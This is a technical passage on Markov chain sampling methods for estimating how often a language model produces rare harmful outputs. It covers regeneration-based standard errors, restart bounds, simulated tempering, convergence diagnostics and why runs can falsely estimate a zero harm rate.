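A standard error doesn't need the same constant for every text. It needs regenerations, and the formula of Mykland, Tierney and Yu finds them after the run. For full restarts the proposal is the model itself, q = p, and the weights are w(x) = exp(βφ(x)), which are never below 1. Set the free constant c to 1. Then K = 1 and ν = p, and an accepted full restart from x to y is a regeneration with probability

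r = 1/min(w(x), w(y)) = exp(−β min(φ(x), φ(y))).

Every accepted full restart out of or into a text with score 0 is therefore a regeneration. Since ν is the model's distribution, the first tour can begin with any completion sampled in the ordinary way, and we don't have to discard anything before the first regeneration.

In the example with four completions and β = 5, a restart has the following chance of starting a new tour.

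| Current text | Weight w | Share of target π | Chance that a restart regenerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 1 | 54.7% | 100% |
| Vague answer | 3.5 | 14.8% | 28.7% |
| Partial instructions | 12.2 | 21.5% | 8.2% |
| Full instructions | 148 | 9.0% | 0.7% |

Averaged over π, the chance is 1/Z, which is 61% here. A tour lasts Z/ρ steps on average, where ρ is the probability of attempting a full restart. With a yes-or-no score, h = 0.00001 and exp(β) = 100,000, Z is about 2. A chain with ρ = 0.1 then has an average tour of 20 steps, although its guaranteed burn-in is millions of steps.

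The user must record which steps were full restarts, and then needs only that record and the harm scores. With just the two texts, the user would have to divide r by the total probability of moving from x to y, summed over every cut that could have produced the move, which requires the model's token probabilities.

When texts vary in length and the restart is just one of the uniformly chosen cuts, the weights become exp(βφ(x))/|x|, and keeping ν = p requires c = 1/L. With L = 100, an accepted restart from a 20-token refusal to a 50-token one is then a regeneration with probability 0.5 instead of 1. Using a separate coin flip to decide whether to restart also avoids this.

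A chain can regenerate often and still give a misleading standard error. Take the yes-or-no score again, with every move a full restart. A tour that begins with a harmless text lasts exactly one step. One tour in 100,000 begins with a harmful text, and it lasts 100,000 steps on average, because the chain hardly ever accepts a move away from that text. The average over all tours is still only 2 steps. These are the rare long tours that Jerison describes, and they contain all of this chain's harmful texts. A run of 10,000 tours has a 90% chance of including none of them, in which case every sampled text is harmless and the standard error is zero.

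Other values of c are possible. With c = exp(β), the formula gives ν = π and the constant regeneration probability Z exp(−β), which is the condition behind the burn-in bound. Each tour then starts with an exact draw from the target, but for the rare harm above it lasts 50,000 restarts on average. For very strong tilts, c = exp(β) regenerates more often than c = 1. If β is 20 in the four-completion example, Z is about 486,000, and a restart begins a new tour about once in 486,000 attempts when c = 1 and once in 1,000 when c = exp(20).

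### Constants for published samplers

Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues study a chain that moves among texts that obey a grammar. They prove that its distance from the target distribution never increases and tends to zero, provided the sampler always has a positive chance of discarding the whole text and restarting. The distance never increases for any chain whose stationary distribution is the target, so only convergence needs the restart. The proof relies on a general theorem about Markov chains and doesn't give a rate of convergence.

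Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues do give an inequality from which a rate follows. Let g(y) be the probability that the model writes y when restricted to tokens the grammar allows. The chance of proposing y is at least g(y) times the chance of a full restart. Blocking some tokens can only raise the probabilities of the rest, so g(y) ≥ p(y) for every valid text. The target is p(y)/v, where v is the probability that an unconstrained completion is valid. For a chain of full restarts, the ratio of target to proposal is therefore at most 1/v, and the argument used for the tilted target gives δ ≥ v.

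For the SQLite test files, v is about 0.004, which gives a burn-in of about 1,150 steps for a tolerance of 0.01. If the cut is uniform over texts of up to 1,024 tokens, the burn-in rises to about 1.2 million steps. But this estimate of v comes from only two valid samples, and its 95% interval goes down to about 0.0005, which would require 9,500 full restarts. The published experiments used at most 10 steps per sample, so this argument doesn't guarantee their accuracy. If v is 0.004, rejection sampling would need about 250 completions for each exact draw.

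As printed, the sampler of Dorman and colleagues never cuts the text at position 0, either in the derivation or in the pseudocode for the main results. The first token therefore never changes, so P(x, y) is zero whenever x and y begin with different tokens, and no positive δ satisfies P(x, y) ≥ δπ(y) for all x and y.

Raising the tilt during the run doesn't help, because each new tilt starts from the text the last one ended with. The chain draws its first token once, from the untilted model, and keeps it throughout. This may matter little in their experiment, because the prompt stops mid-word, at "rhinoc", and the extreme completion they print begins with "eros", as most others probably do. But if a chat model is asked a dangerous question, the first token may well determine whether it refuses or answers. Allowing a cut at 0 would fix the sampler.

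Dorman and colleagues tilt towards two properties of a text, and the restart bound is very different for each. One is a readability index, which they capped at 15. They report that the chain worked better with the cap, because rare texts with extreme values had led to very low acceptance rates. The bound gives a reason to expect this. For a score that ranges from φ_min to φ_max, exp(−β) becomes exp(−β(φ_max − φ_min)), so cutting off the extremes raises the guaranteed constant.

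The other property is the logarithm of the text's own probability. Tilting by β times log p turns p into p^(1+β), which is the power distribution that Karan and Du use for reasoning. For a target proportional to p^α and restarts drawn from p, the constant is the smallest value of p(x)/π(x):

δ = Σ p(x)^α / (max p(x))^(α−1).

Suppose every token is independently one of two, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and α = 4. Both the sum and the maximum are products over tokens, so δ is a product as well, with the factor

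(0.9⁴ + 0.1⁴)/0.9³ = 0.90

for each token. At 100 tokens δ is about 0.00003, and the guaranteed burn-in is 170,000 full restarts. At 1,000 tokens δ is about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶. A harm score between 0 and 1 does not cause this collapse, since exp(−β) is the same for a sentence and for a book.

The restarts need not come from p, since Karan and Du allow any proposal model and sampling strategy, including sampling at a low temperature. In the example with independent tokens, a temperature of 1/4 samples the power distribution exactly, so δ = 1. When tokens depend on each other, low-temperature restarts can do worse than restarts from p. In the earlier example of a model that begins with a or b, with α = 2, restarts from p give δ = 0.70 and restarts at temperature 1/2 give δ = 0.54, because the low temperature favours b while the target favours a.

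Karan and Du warn that the number of steps may grow exponentially, especially with long texts. They therefore build the text in blocks, running the chain on the first block, then on the first two, and so on. This should give the final stage a better starting point, but it doesn't change δ for that stage. Since each stage has its own target distribution, only tours from the final stage could be used to compute a standard error for the finished text.

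### Simulated tempering

A chain at a single strong tilt rarely regenerates because it must accept a fresh, probably harmless completion in place of a harmful one. Simulated tempering lets the tilt vary during the run. Biron-Lattes, Campbell and Bouchard-Côté (2023) base a general regenerative method on simulated tempering in *Automatic regenerative simulation via non-reversible simulated tempering*, and credit Geyer and Thompson (1995) with pointing out that tempering produces regenerations.

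The user chooses a ladder of tilt strengths 0 = β₀ < β₁ < … < β_N. The state is now a text together with a level i, and each step has two parts. First the chain updates the text. At level i > 0 it makes a suffix-resampling move for the tilt β_i. At level 0 the target is the model itself, so the chain simply discards the text and samples a fresh completion. Then it proposes to go up or down one level with the text unchanged, and accepts the new level j with probability

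min(1, exp((β_j − β_i)φ(x) + c_j − c_i)).

The constants c_i control how much time the chain spends at each level. The rule needs only the harm score, not p(x) or the unknown normalising constants.

Each visit to level 0 ends with an ordinary completion from the model, regardless of what happened at higher levels, so each such draw is a regeneration. This requires no minorization constant, no coin flips after the run and no density calculation. The chain also no longer has to replace a harmful text with a harmless one in a single unlikely jump, because it can move the text down to level 0 in stages and discard it there.

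In the long run, the chain is at text x and level i with probability proportional to p(x) exp(c_i + β_iφ(x)). To recover the deployed harm rate from all levels at once, give each visited text the weight

u(x) = 1 / Σ exp(c_i + β_iφ(x)), summed over i = 0, …, N.

Summing the long-run probabilities over levels gives p(x)/u(x), so the weight restores p, and

h = E[sum of 1_H u over a tour] / E[sum of u over a tour].

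This is a special case of the ratio theorem that Biron-Lattes and colleagues state for tours. Their estimator uses only the texts at the top level because they want that level's distribution, whereas a harm rate requires the distribution at the bottom level. The user chose the c_i, so everything in u is known. The standard error is the one given earlier for reweighted tours, with these two sums as A_r and B_r.

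In the earlier example of four completions, with two levels, β = 0 and β = 5, setting c₁ = −log 1.646 makes the chain spend half its time at each level. The weights u are 0.62 for a refusal, 0.32 for a vague answer, 0.12 for partial instructions and 0.011 for full instructions. Full instructions make up 4.6% of all visited texts, so the numerator is 0.046 × 0.011 ≈ 0.0005. Dividing by the denominator, 0.5, gives 0.001, the true harm rate.

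The level at β = 0 also fixes a problem with the earlier chain at β = 20, which hardly ever visited a refusal. With half the time spent at β = 0, refusals make up 45% of the sample. But the chain could not use just these two levels, because it would accept the jump from 0 to 20 only 0.23% of the time. It needs intermediate levels that are close enough together for it to move up through them and numerous enough to span the range.

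The hard part is choosing the c_i. The chain visits all levels equally often if c_i = −log Z(β_i), but these values are unknown. Biron-Lattes and colleagues found that with badly chosen values, simulated tempering "fails catastrophically" and produces no samples even a few levels above the base. Their tuning procedure estimates the c_i and spaces the levels so that the chain rejects moves about equally often between each pair of neighbouring levels. The tours are valid only if these settings stay fixed throughout the run used for the estimate.

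They also replace the random choice between up and down with a rule that the chain keeps moving in one direction until it fails to change level, then turns round. A tour starts with a fresh completion heading up and ends when the chain is back at the base heading down. With 11 equally visited levels, the average tour has 22 steps, two of them at the top.

To measure how well tours connect the two ends, Biron-Lattes and colleagues define tour effectiveness as E[v]²/E[v²], where v is the number of visits to the top level in a tour. It is 1 if every tour has the same number of visits and close to 0 if a few tours have nearly all the visits. When there are many tours, the variance of the estimated top-level average of a function between −1 and 1 is at most 4 divided by the product of the tour effectiveness and the number of tours.

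If the chain rejects a fraction ρ_i of the moves between levels i − 1 and i, and visits all levels equally, the effectiveness is

1/(1 + 2Σ ρ_i/(1 − ρ_i))

with persistent directions and 1/(4N − 1 + 4Σ ρ_i/(1 − ρ_i)) with random ones. For N = 10 and a rejection rate of 20% at every level, the values are 0.17 and 0.02. Adding ever more levels drives the second towards zero but not the first.

These formulas assume that a single update makes the score independent of its previous value. Biron-Lattes and colleagues treat this as an idealisation and test their method on problems where the assumption fails. It fails badly for rare harms. The sampler can climb from a harmless text to the top and return without finding a harmful one, while a tour that finds one may stay near the top for a very long time. The tour effectiveness estimated from a run that found no harmful texts would look excellent.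 In general, the variance can be infinite even for a bounded function, though not for texts of limited length.

*Perfect simulation for sample-based inference* uses simulated tempering to construct algorithms that sample exactly from the intended distribution. These algorithms are related to rejection sampling and can be considerably more efficient than it, but they are less efficient than the Markov chains they are built from.

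### Several chains at different tilts

A user can also run k separate chains at fixed tilts β₁, …, β_k and pool the texts, instead of running one chain that changes its tilt. The weights have the same form as u(x), but without the c_i the user must estimate the ratios between the normalising constants Z(β_l) from the data.

Geyer's method, as Roy, Tan and Flegal (2015), in *Estimating standard errors for importance sampling estimators with multiple Markov chains*, describe it, is to pretend not to know which chain produced each text. If chain l supplied a share a_l of the pooled sample, a text with score φ came from it with probability

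(a_l exp(β_lφ)/Z_l) / Σ (a_s exp(β_sφ)/Z_s), summed over s = 1, …, k.

The user picks the constants Z_l under which these probabilities best predict which source each text actually came from. Multiplying every constant by the same number doesn't change the predictions, so the fit determines only the constants' ratios, which are enough for h. The model's own probabilities cancel here too. Dorman and colleagues solve equivalent equations when they combine their tilted chains with direct samples.

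The result's error bar must include the uncertainty in the estimated constants. Doss and Tan, in *Estimates and standard errors for ratios of normalizing constants*, obtain such an error bar by regenerative simulation. They cut each chain into independent blocks, called tours, and use the spread of the tours to compute a covariance matrix for the estimated ratios. The standard errors are also valid for independent samples, so completions sampled directly at β = 0 need no special treatment.

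Doss and Tan also let the user set the weights a_l instead of fixing them at each chain's share of the sample. A long chain whose texts hardly change carries little information for its length, so it should get less weight. According to Roy and colleagues, Doss and Tan choose the values that minimise the total estimated variance of the ratios.

The method requires geometric ergodicity and a usable minorization condition for every chain. Roy and colleagues say that meeting these requirements can be extremely difficult, and that successful applications have taken much trial and error and mostly involved low-dimensional Gibbs samplers. They therefore use batch means instead of tours.

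For text, restarts remove the first half of the difficulty, because the same formula for r applies at every tilt with only β changed. There may still be too few regenerations. Each chain needs its own tours, and the chains at the strongest tilts, which supply most of the harmful texts, may have very few. To get error bars, Dorman and colleagues instead resample whole independent chains with replacement, recompute the estimate 100 times and take an interval from the results. This method needs no regenerations, but it does need enough independent chains to show how much the chains differ.

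In parallel tempering, chains at neighbouring tilts exchange texts. Biron-Lattes and colleagues use a version by Syed and co-workers to tune their own sampler, partly because it needs no c_i. If the chain at β = 0 draws a fresh completion at every step, fresh texts enter there and move up through the exchanges. However, the whole system regenerates only if all the levels regenerate in the same step. A fresh text at β = 0 is not enough, because the other chains still hold their old texts.

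In the comparison by Biron-Lattes and colleagues, simulated tempering, once tuned, also makes better use of many processors. Its tours are independent, so any number of machines can run them without exchanging messages, whereas parallel tempering gains little from more processors once its ladder has the best number of levels.

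## How fast do chains over text converge in practice?

Only experiments can show how much faster a chain over text converges than its restart bound guarantees. Published experiments use between one and 40,000 steps per target, and their evidence for convergence also varies widely.

### Forty thousand steps per tilt

Dorman and colleagues ran the longest of these chains, on TinyStories-8M with a single prompt. For each of their two properties, readability and log-probability, they used ten tilt strengths in each direction and ran ten parallel chains of 40,000 suffix-resampling steps at each strength. This produced eight million texts per property and used 400 million tokens, about as many as their direct samples.

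The tilted chains gave estimates for texts orders of magnitude rarer than any that direct sampling could detect. These estimates therefore can't be checked against direct sampling, and their accuracy depends on how well the chains converged. Dorman and colleagues dropped the first 10% of steps at each tilt, discarded every tilt that failed a convergence test based on the Gelman–Rubin statistic, and compared the final estimates with those from only the first half of each run.

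In parts of the tails, doubling the number of steps changed the estimate by nearly as much as the final estimate itself. Dorman and colleagues conclude that these estimates are likely to be of the right order of magnitude, which is optimistic. If the final estimate were a plain average of the two halves of the run, a change that large would mean that nearly all the evidence came from one half. The first half would have given either about twice the final value or almost zero, and in the second case a user who stopped halfway would have concluded that such texts practically never occur.

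These changes were comparable to the half-width of the 96% confidence interval, or slightly smaller. Dorman and colleagues infer that longer chains would reduce the error more than additional chains, because additional chains don't reduce the bias. But random error also shifts an estimate when a run doubles in length. If the two halves are independent, chance alone typically changes the estimate by one standard error, or about half of that half-width. The comparison is therefore some evidence of bias, but it doesn't measure how large the bias is. The interval is computed by resampling whole chains, so it can't account for a region that all the chains miss.

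Some chains got stuck. At strong tilts they often stayed at a single extreme text, since almost any change made it less extreme. Chains steered towards hard-to-read text often ended in long repetitions that they could not leave. The start of a text is especially slow to change. A move rewrites the nth of 100 tokens with a probability of about n in 100, and a move that rewrites an early token also discards most of what made the text extreme, so the chain usually rejects it.

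### What the Gelman–Rubin statistic can detect

The Gelman–Rubin statistic compares several chains that have the same target. Take J chains of L steps each and one numerical property of the texts, such as readability. Let W be the average variance within a chain, and V the variance of the J chain averages. Then

GR = (L − 1)/L + V/W.

When all the chains have converged and run long enough, their averages nearly agree and GR is close to 1, but V is large if the chains are stuck in different places. Dorman and colleagues keep a tilt only if GR is below 1.1, so V must be less than about a tenth of W.

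This is a lenient threshold, even as a test of precision. The average of m independent draws has variance W/m, so a ratio of 0.1 corresponds to ten independent draws. A chain with 36,000 retained steps can pass even if those steps are worth only about ten independent texts. (Some software takes the square root of the formula, which makes a threshold of 1.1 about half as strict.)

A low value also doesn't show that burn-in is complete, because the statistic compares the chains with one another and not with the target. Suppose the target is split evenly between two regions, and a chain crosses from one to the other with probability one in a million per step. If ten chains start in the same region and run for 40,000 steps, the chance that none of them crosses is 67%. GR is then close to 1, although the total variation distance from the target is still 0.46. Starting the chains far apart makes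 this failure less likely, but the user has to know where the regions are.

The sampler of Dorman and colleagues, for example, keeps each chain's first token fixed. If a possible first token has a probability of 1%, there is a 90% chance that none of ten chains begins with it. The ten chains can then agree perfectly even though they all miss every text that starts with that token.

The statistic also assesses convergence only for the property it is computed on. For example, chains with the same average readability may contain texts on different subjects. For the harm indicator, if no chain has reached a harmful text, V and W are both zero and GR is undefined.

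Discarding the tilts that fail does not fully repair the run either, because each tilt starts from the last text of the one before it. A value above 1.1 is good evidence that the chains have not converged or are too short, but a value below 1.1 does not establish how many steps are enough to bring the distance below a stated tolerance.

### Redrawing one token at a time

*Mixing Times of Glauber Dynamics on Masked Language Models* (Sana, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) combines proofs with experiments on BERT and similar models. The chain, which physicists call Glauber dynamics, picks a random position, hides the token there and draws a replacement from the model's prediction, with no accept-or-reject test. The temperature τ divides the model's scores before they become probabilities.

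The chain converges quickly if the tokens have little influence on each other. Let c_ij be the largest total variation distance between two predictions for position i when only the token at position j differs. Let α be the largest total influence on any one position, which is the maximum over i of Σ c_ij, summed over j. If α < 1, a chain over texts of n tokens is within ε of its long-run distribution after at most

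n (log n + log(1/ε)) / (1 − α)

steps, so the time grows only as n log n.

The proof is a coupling argument. Two copies of the chain update the same position at each step and draw the same token as often as possible. Let d be the largest probability, over all positions, that the copies differ there. After an update, they differ at the updated position with probability at most αd. Each position has a 1/n chance of being the one updated, so every step multiplies the bound on d by 1 − (1 − α)/n. The copies differ anywhere at all with probability at most nd, which leads to the formula. (The printed proof instead adds up the influences that one position has on all the others. That is a different sum from α as the paper defines it, but either sum gives the bound.)

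For BERT, this condition fails at any temperature where the output is readable. On a 14-token sentence, Sana and colleagues estimate that α is at least 1.04 at a temperature of 10 and at least 0.94 at 11. Both figures are lower bounds, so the condition fails at 10 and might also fail at 11. Samples at temperature 10 are already strings of unrelated words and word fragments. In experiments, chains converge quickly at much lower temperatures, from about 1.5 to 2, probably because α measures the worst case. Words constrain each other most in coherent sentences, and a chain at high temperature spends little time in those.

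At low temperatures there is a bound in the other direction. Take a set of texts B, and consider every position where a change could take the chain out of B. Suppose the current token there is always the model's first choice, and its score exceeds that of every token leading out of B by at least Δ. Each of those tokens then has a probability of at most exp(−Δ/τ). With a vocabulary of v tokens, the chain leaves B with probability at most v exp(−Δ/τ) per step. If B has at most half of the long-run probability, then from some starting texts the chain needs at least

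exp(Δ/τ) / (4v)

steps to come within 1/4 of its long-run distribution. This time is exponential in 1/τ. It is exponential in the length of the text only if Δ grows in proportion to the length.

### Traps

Sana and colleagues ran 30 BERT chains for 10,000 steps each at a temperature of 1 to see whether real chains behave this way. They looked for traps, which are stretches where the text's meaning hardly changes, and measured meaning with an embedding, a vector that represents it. They found 17 traps, which lasted 671 steps on average and 4,950 at most.

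| Text in the trap | Steps | Smallest score margin | Every token the first choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A row of 15 full stops | 4,950 | 7.46 | Yes |
| A sentence about points for winners and losers | 1,200 | −1.06 | No |
| A line of dialogue about "six months ago" | 1,050 | −1.09 | No |
| A sentence about a theme song for *Jesus Christ Superstar* | 650 | 0.56 | Yes |
| A fragment of a numbered list | 650 | −9.56 | No |

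Only four of the 17 traps satisfy the condition of the lower bound, and even for those the bound is too small to be useful. BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 tokens, so the bound for the row of full stops is only 0.014 steps. With the same margin, it would be about 25 steps at a temperature of 0.5 and about 75 million at 0.25. In the other 13 traps, at least one token was not the model's most probable choice, but the surrounding words were stable enough to keep the chain nearby.

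A chain should spend a lot of time at a text with a high long-run probability, but long stays make averages imprecise. The row of full stops took up 1.65% of all 300,000 steps, in one visit by one chain. If a judge had labelled only that text harmful, the estimated harmful share would have been 1.65%. The standard error calculated from the spread between the 30 chains would also have been 1.65 percentage points.

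Sana and colleagues also describe a basin they consider certified, made up of 100-token texts with at least 90 exclamation marks. They sampled 200 texts with exactly 90 and calculated the expected change in the number of exclamation marks after one step. It was positive for every text, with a minimum of 0.024 at temperature 1. They conclude that the time to escape is exponential in the length of the text. But the usual argument for an exponential escape time requires upward drift for every text across a whole range of counts, and they only sampled texts at the boundary, so their results make slow escape plausible but don't prove it.

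Another of their experiments resembles estimating a harm rate. They started 50 BERT chains from texts on five topics, ten per topic, and used a classifier to score how political the text had become. After 10,000 steps, the average score was 0.036 for the chains that started from sport and 0.174 for those that started from food. If the chains had converged, these averages would differ only by chance. Most of the difference comes from two food chains, which scored 0.876 and 0.497, while the other eight averaged 0.046. Ten chains per topic are too few to show whether the starting topic still mattered.

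### How much a coupling time can prove

The transition near temperature 1.5 to 2 comes from an experiment on RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT. Sana and colleagues started two copies of the chain from unrelated web passages, updated them with the same kind of coupling as in the proof, and recorded when the two texts became identical. Pairs met quickly above the transition, but well below it the median pair had not met after 10,000 steps. The transition occurred at higher temperatures for longer texts.

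Meeting times are better evidence of convergence than a Gelman–Rubin statistic because, as in the proof of the Doeblin bound, the probability that the copies have not met by step t is an upper bound on the total variation distance between their distributions. At the median meeting time, this bound is only 0.5. It falls to 0.01 only once 99% of pairs have met. If 300 independent pairs had all met by some step, we could say with 95% confidence that the probability of not having met by then is at most about 1%.

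Even then, the result would show only that the chain forgets which web passage it started from. Bounding the chain's distance from its long-run distribution requires either starting one copy in that distribution or using a bound that holds for every possible start. If the copies don't meet, the result is also inconclusive, because a different coupling might have brought them together sooner.

For BERT, Sana and colleagues also measured how long chains took to move a set distance from the starting text's meaning. At a temperature of 1.4, the median time grew in proportion to n log n, as in the upper bound. But a chain can move far from its start without getting close to its long-run distribution.

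### A long-run distribution that nobody specified

Even if a one-token chain converges, it is unclear what it converges to, because a masked model's predictions may not fit any joint distribution. Sana and colleagues check this with a rectangle test. They start with a text x and replace the tokens at two positions to get a text z. The replacements can be made in either order, so there are two routes from x to z. For each replacement, they take the logarithm of the ratio of the model's probability for the new token to its probability for the old one.

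If all the predictions came from one joint distribution π, each of these logarithms would be the difference in log π between two neighbouring texts. The logarithms along either route would then sum to log π(z) − log π(x). The test subtracts one total from the other, and a nonzero result proves that no joint distribution fits the predictions.

The earlier two-word example from Goyal, Dyer and Berg-Kirkpatrick, where one conditional distribution gives a 99% match and the other is a coin flip, fails badly. Changing both words from a to b gives a log probability ratio of log(1/99), or −4.6, if the first word changes first, and +4.6 if the second does.

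Sana and colleagues tested 300 rectangles on each of five masked models. The average size of the discrepancy ranged from 0.64 for BERT-base to 0.80 for BERT-large, so the two routes typically differ by a factor of about two. Larger models did not have smaller discrepancies. GPT-2 generates text from left to right and so defines a joint distribution, which makes its discrepancy exactly zero.

The chain still has a unique long-run distribution, because every token has a positive probability at every step. But nobody chose that distribution, and there is no formula for it, even up to a constant. The fraction of harmful texts along the chain would therefore be a property of the sampling procedure, and reweighting could not turn it into the deployed harm rate h, because the weights require the ratio between the model distribution p and the chain's distribution. An accept-or-reject test, like the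 one Goyal and colleagues added, gives the chain a known target distribution again.

### Ten steps under a grammar

Chains that rewrite suffixes with a left-to-right model do have a specified target. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues measured how close such chains get to it in one to ten steps, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In each of 36 benchmark problems, the model had to write either a short formal expression or a parse tree of an English sentence. They ran each version of the chain 100 times per problem, starting each run from a text produced by constrained decoding, which blocks invalid tokens.

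The measure of convergence was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(sampler's probability / target probability) over the sampler's output. After ten steps, the divergence was smaller than constrained decoding's by a factor of 5.07 for chains of full restarts, 2.11 for chains with uniformly chosen cuts, and 2.42 for chains with cuts concentrated where the model was uncertain (geometric means over problems).

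It makes sense that full restarts did better in such short runs. In a text of 100 tokens, ten uniformly chosen cuts have only about a 10% chance of including a full restart, so most chains keep the opening of their first text. Ten full restarts give eleven independent drafts to compare. They also generate about twice as many tokens per step, because a uniform cut rewrites only about half the text on average. A comparison at equal numbers of tokens would have given the suffix chain about 20 steps.

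The factors are unreliable because Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues could not compute the target over all valid texts, so they approximated it using only the texts that had appeared in their runs. If those texts hold a share m of the target's probability, every measured divergence is too low by log(1/m). This error cancels in differences between samplers but distorts their ratios. For example, if m is 1%, measured divergences of 1.0 and 0.2 correspond to true ones of 5.6 and 4.8, so an apparent factor of 5 is really 1.17.

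The sampler's distribution is also estimated by counting only 100 texts, so even an exact sampler could show a large divergence from the target. If it drew 100 different texts from 10,000 equally likely ones, the measured divergence would be log 100, or about 4.6. The experiments therefore support the ranking of the samplers, but they don't show how far any of them is from the target.

One reported setting is a top-p of 0.9, which limits the model at each step to the most probable tokens that together make up 90% of the probability. A restart can then never propose a valid text that needs an excluded token. If the target still includes such texts, the convergence proof fails, and so does the restart constant derived from it.

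Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues also used the samples to test the SQLite database engine. Of the three chains, the one that used full restarts had the lowest divergence but exercised the least of SQLite's code, while the one that cut at uncertain points exercised the most.

### Accuracy as evidence of convergence

Karan and Du judged their power sampler mainly by the accuracy of its answers. They built each text in blocks of 192 tokens and ran the chain for ten steps after adding each block. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 49.6% correctly with ordinary sampling, 69.0% at a low temperature and 74.8% with the chain. Accuracy rose by three to four points between two and ten steps per block and changed little beyond ten.

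The plateau is weak evidence of convergence, because a chain that is stuck rejecting nearly every proposal would also produce one. The average answer had 679 tokens, so each step in the final stage had at most about a 1 in 679 chance of being a full restart, and ten steps would include one at most about 1.5% of the time. Karan and Du also warn that convergence times can be exponential.

Accuracy is better at revealing a lack of convergence. A correct answer is one event, so a three-point difference in accuracy between two and ten steps means the two distributions are at least 0.03 apart in total variation, averaged over the problems. At least one of them is therefore 0.015 or more from the target on average.

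Results from He and colleagues show that accuracy is weak evidence of convergence. On the same benchmark, they compared the chain with several other methods, including best-of-N, which draws several answers and keeps the most probable one. Best-of-N was more accurate than the chain, although it does not aim to sample from the power distribution. They argue that the chain's performance suffers because its acceptance rate drops sharply when a move rewrites a large part of the text, but they report no acceptance rates.

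Karan, Chen and Du (2026), in *Finetuning with Sampling*, come closer to measuring convergence. They use a chain to rewrite expert solutions in a style the model would be likely to produce, then train the model on the results. The chain's target is the model's distribution p restricted to a set C of texts equivalent to the expert's. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on chemistry problems, the measured divergence from p fell steadily as the number of steps rose from zero to ten.

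The curve shows that the chain is approaching its target, but not how far it still has to go. The divergence from p equals the divergence from the target plus log(1/Z), where Z is the probability that the model produces a text in C by itself. A fully converged chain would therefore level off at log(1/Z), but Z is unknown. Karan and colleagues also prove that the divergence from p never rises, however slowly the chain converges, so a steady fall doesn't show that the chain is converging quickly.

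There are two further reasons for caution. Karan and colleagues use the proposal distribution's token probabilities to estimate the divergence. After several accept-or-reject steps, the chain's output no longer follows that distribution, so the estimate is too small. They also rely on a prompt to keep the proposals inside C. The acceptance rule does not exclude any proposals that fall outside C, so the chain can move closer to p simply by losing the expert's content.

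None of these studies of left-to-right models counts regenerations or reports coupling times, although both would be easy to record. A study could measure coupling times by running two copies of a chain that propose the same fresh completion at each full restart and use the same random number to accept or reject it. The copies would become identical as soon as both accepted.

The choice of starting texts would matter a great deal, however. In the earlier example, the harm score is yes-or-no, every proposal is a full restart, and the target is half harmful. Two copies that start from harmless completions both accept the first proposal, whatever it is, and meet after one step. The text they share is an ordinary draw from the model, which is harmful once in 100,000 times, so its distribution is still 0.5 away from the target.

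## What goes wrong when harmful outputs are rare?

The clearest case is the earlier chain of full restarts with a yes-or-no harm score. With h = 0.00001 and exp(β) = 100,000, its target distribution puts half its probability on harmful texts. The chain moves from a harmless text to a harmful one with probability about 0.00001 per step, because only one proposal in 100,000 is harmful. It moves back with about the same probability, because it accepts only one in 100,000 of the proposed moves from a harmful text to a harmless one.

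### A run that estimates everything as zero

If the chain starts from a harmless text and runs for 10,000 steps, the chance that no harmful text appears is 0.99999^10,000, or about 90%. With c = 1, every step out of a harmless text is a regeneration, so all the tours in a run with no harmful text have length 1.

| Quantity | Estimate from the run | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful share of the target | 0 | 0.5 |
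| Deployed harm rate h | 0 | 0.00001 |
| Variance constant σ² for the harmful share | 0 | 25,000 |
| η, the constant in the burn-in estimate | 0 | 50,000 |
| Burn-in for a tolerance of 0.01 | 0 steps | 196,000 steps |

A chain that starts at a harmless text is at a harmful one after t steps with probability ½(1 − 0.99998^t). At step 10,000 this probability is 9%, so the total variation distance from the target is still 0.41.

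This chain regenerates at every step of the run but has barely begun to converge, contrary to Chen and Botev's intuition that a chain that regenerates often should converge fast. Their diagnostic plot of the time since the last regeneration would not reveal the problem, because that time is always zero. Batch means also give a standard error of zero. With ten chains instead of one, there is still a 37% chance that none of them samples a harmful output, in which case resampling the chains gives an interval from zero to zero.

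As long as the chain is at harmless texts, each step replaces the text with a fresh completion from the model. The run is therefore equivalent to 10,000 direct samples, and the tilt has had no effect. Someone who draws 10,000 completions directly can see that this is too few to detect a rate of one in 100,000. The chain's user chose a target that is half harmful to avoid that limit, and nothing in the output shows that the attempt failed.

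An analysis that keeps only complete tours can discard the harmful text a run has found. Harmful tours last 100,000 steps on average, so a run of 10,000 steps that enters one will usually end before the tour does. About 9.5% of runs reach a harmful text, but only 0.5% complete a harmful tour. Stopping at the first regeneration after step 10,000, as Łatuszyński and colleagues do, avoids this loss, but the run then continues for another 100,000 steps on average whenever step 10,000 falls inside a harmful tour.

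### Why strong consistency allows this

All the conditions for strong consistency hold here. The chain is uniformly ergodic, and the mean squared tour length is about 200,000, which is large but finite. If the run continues, a harmful output will appear with probability one and the estimated standard error will approach the right value.

But the theorem gives no run length by which this must have happened. In this example, the chance of having seen no harm is 37% after 100,000 steps and 5% after 300,000. For any run length n, a chain with a harm rate of 0.01/n has a 99% chance of giving a false zero, even though the estimator is strongly consistent for that chain too. A user who doesn't know the harm rate h can't tell which case applies.

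The stopping rule that Jones and colleagues study makes this problem worse, because an interval of width zero is narrower than any chosen width, so the rule would stop the run at the earliest step it allows. Their minimum run length protects against this only if it is much longer than 1/h.

### What zero harmful tours can support

A sample with no harmful texts still gives an upper bound on q, the probability that a tour contains a harmful text. The tours are independent, so the probability that n of them are all harmless is (1 − q)ⁿ. This falls below 5% once q exceeds about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.0. So after n tours without harm, 3/n is an approximate 95% upper bound on q, a result known as the rule of three. For 10,000 tours the bound is 0.0003.

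This is nearly useless as a statement about the target, because the run is compatible with almost any target. For example, one tour in 3,300 could be harmful, and harmful tours could last 100,000 steps on average. There could then be 0.0003 × 100,000 = 30 harmful steps for every harmless one, a harmful share of 30/31, or 0.97.

The bound on the deployed rate is more useful. A tour in this chain contains harm only if it starts with a harmful text, and tours start with ordinary completions from the model. So q equals h, and the run gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 0.0003 on h. Ten thousand direct samples with no harmful text would give the same bound.

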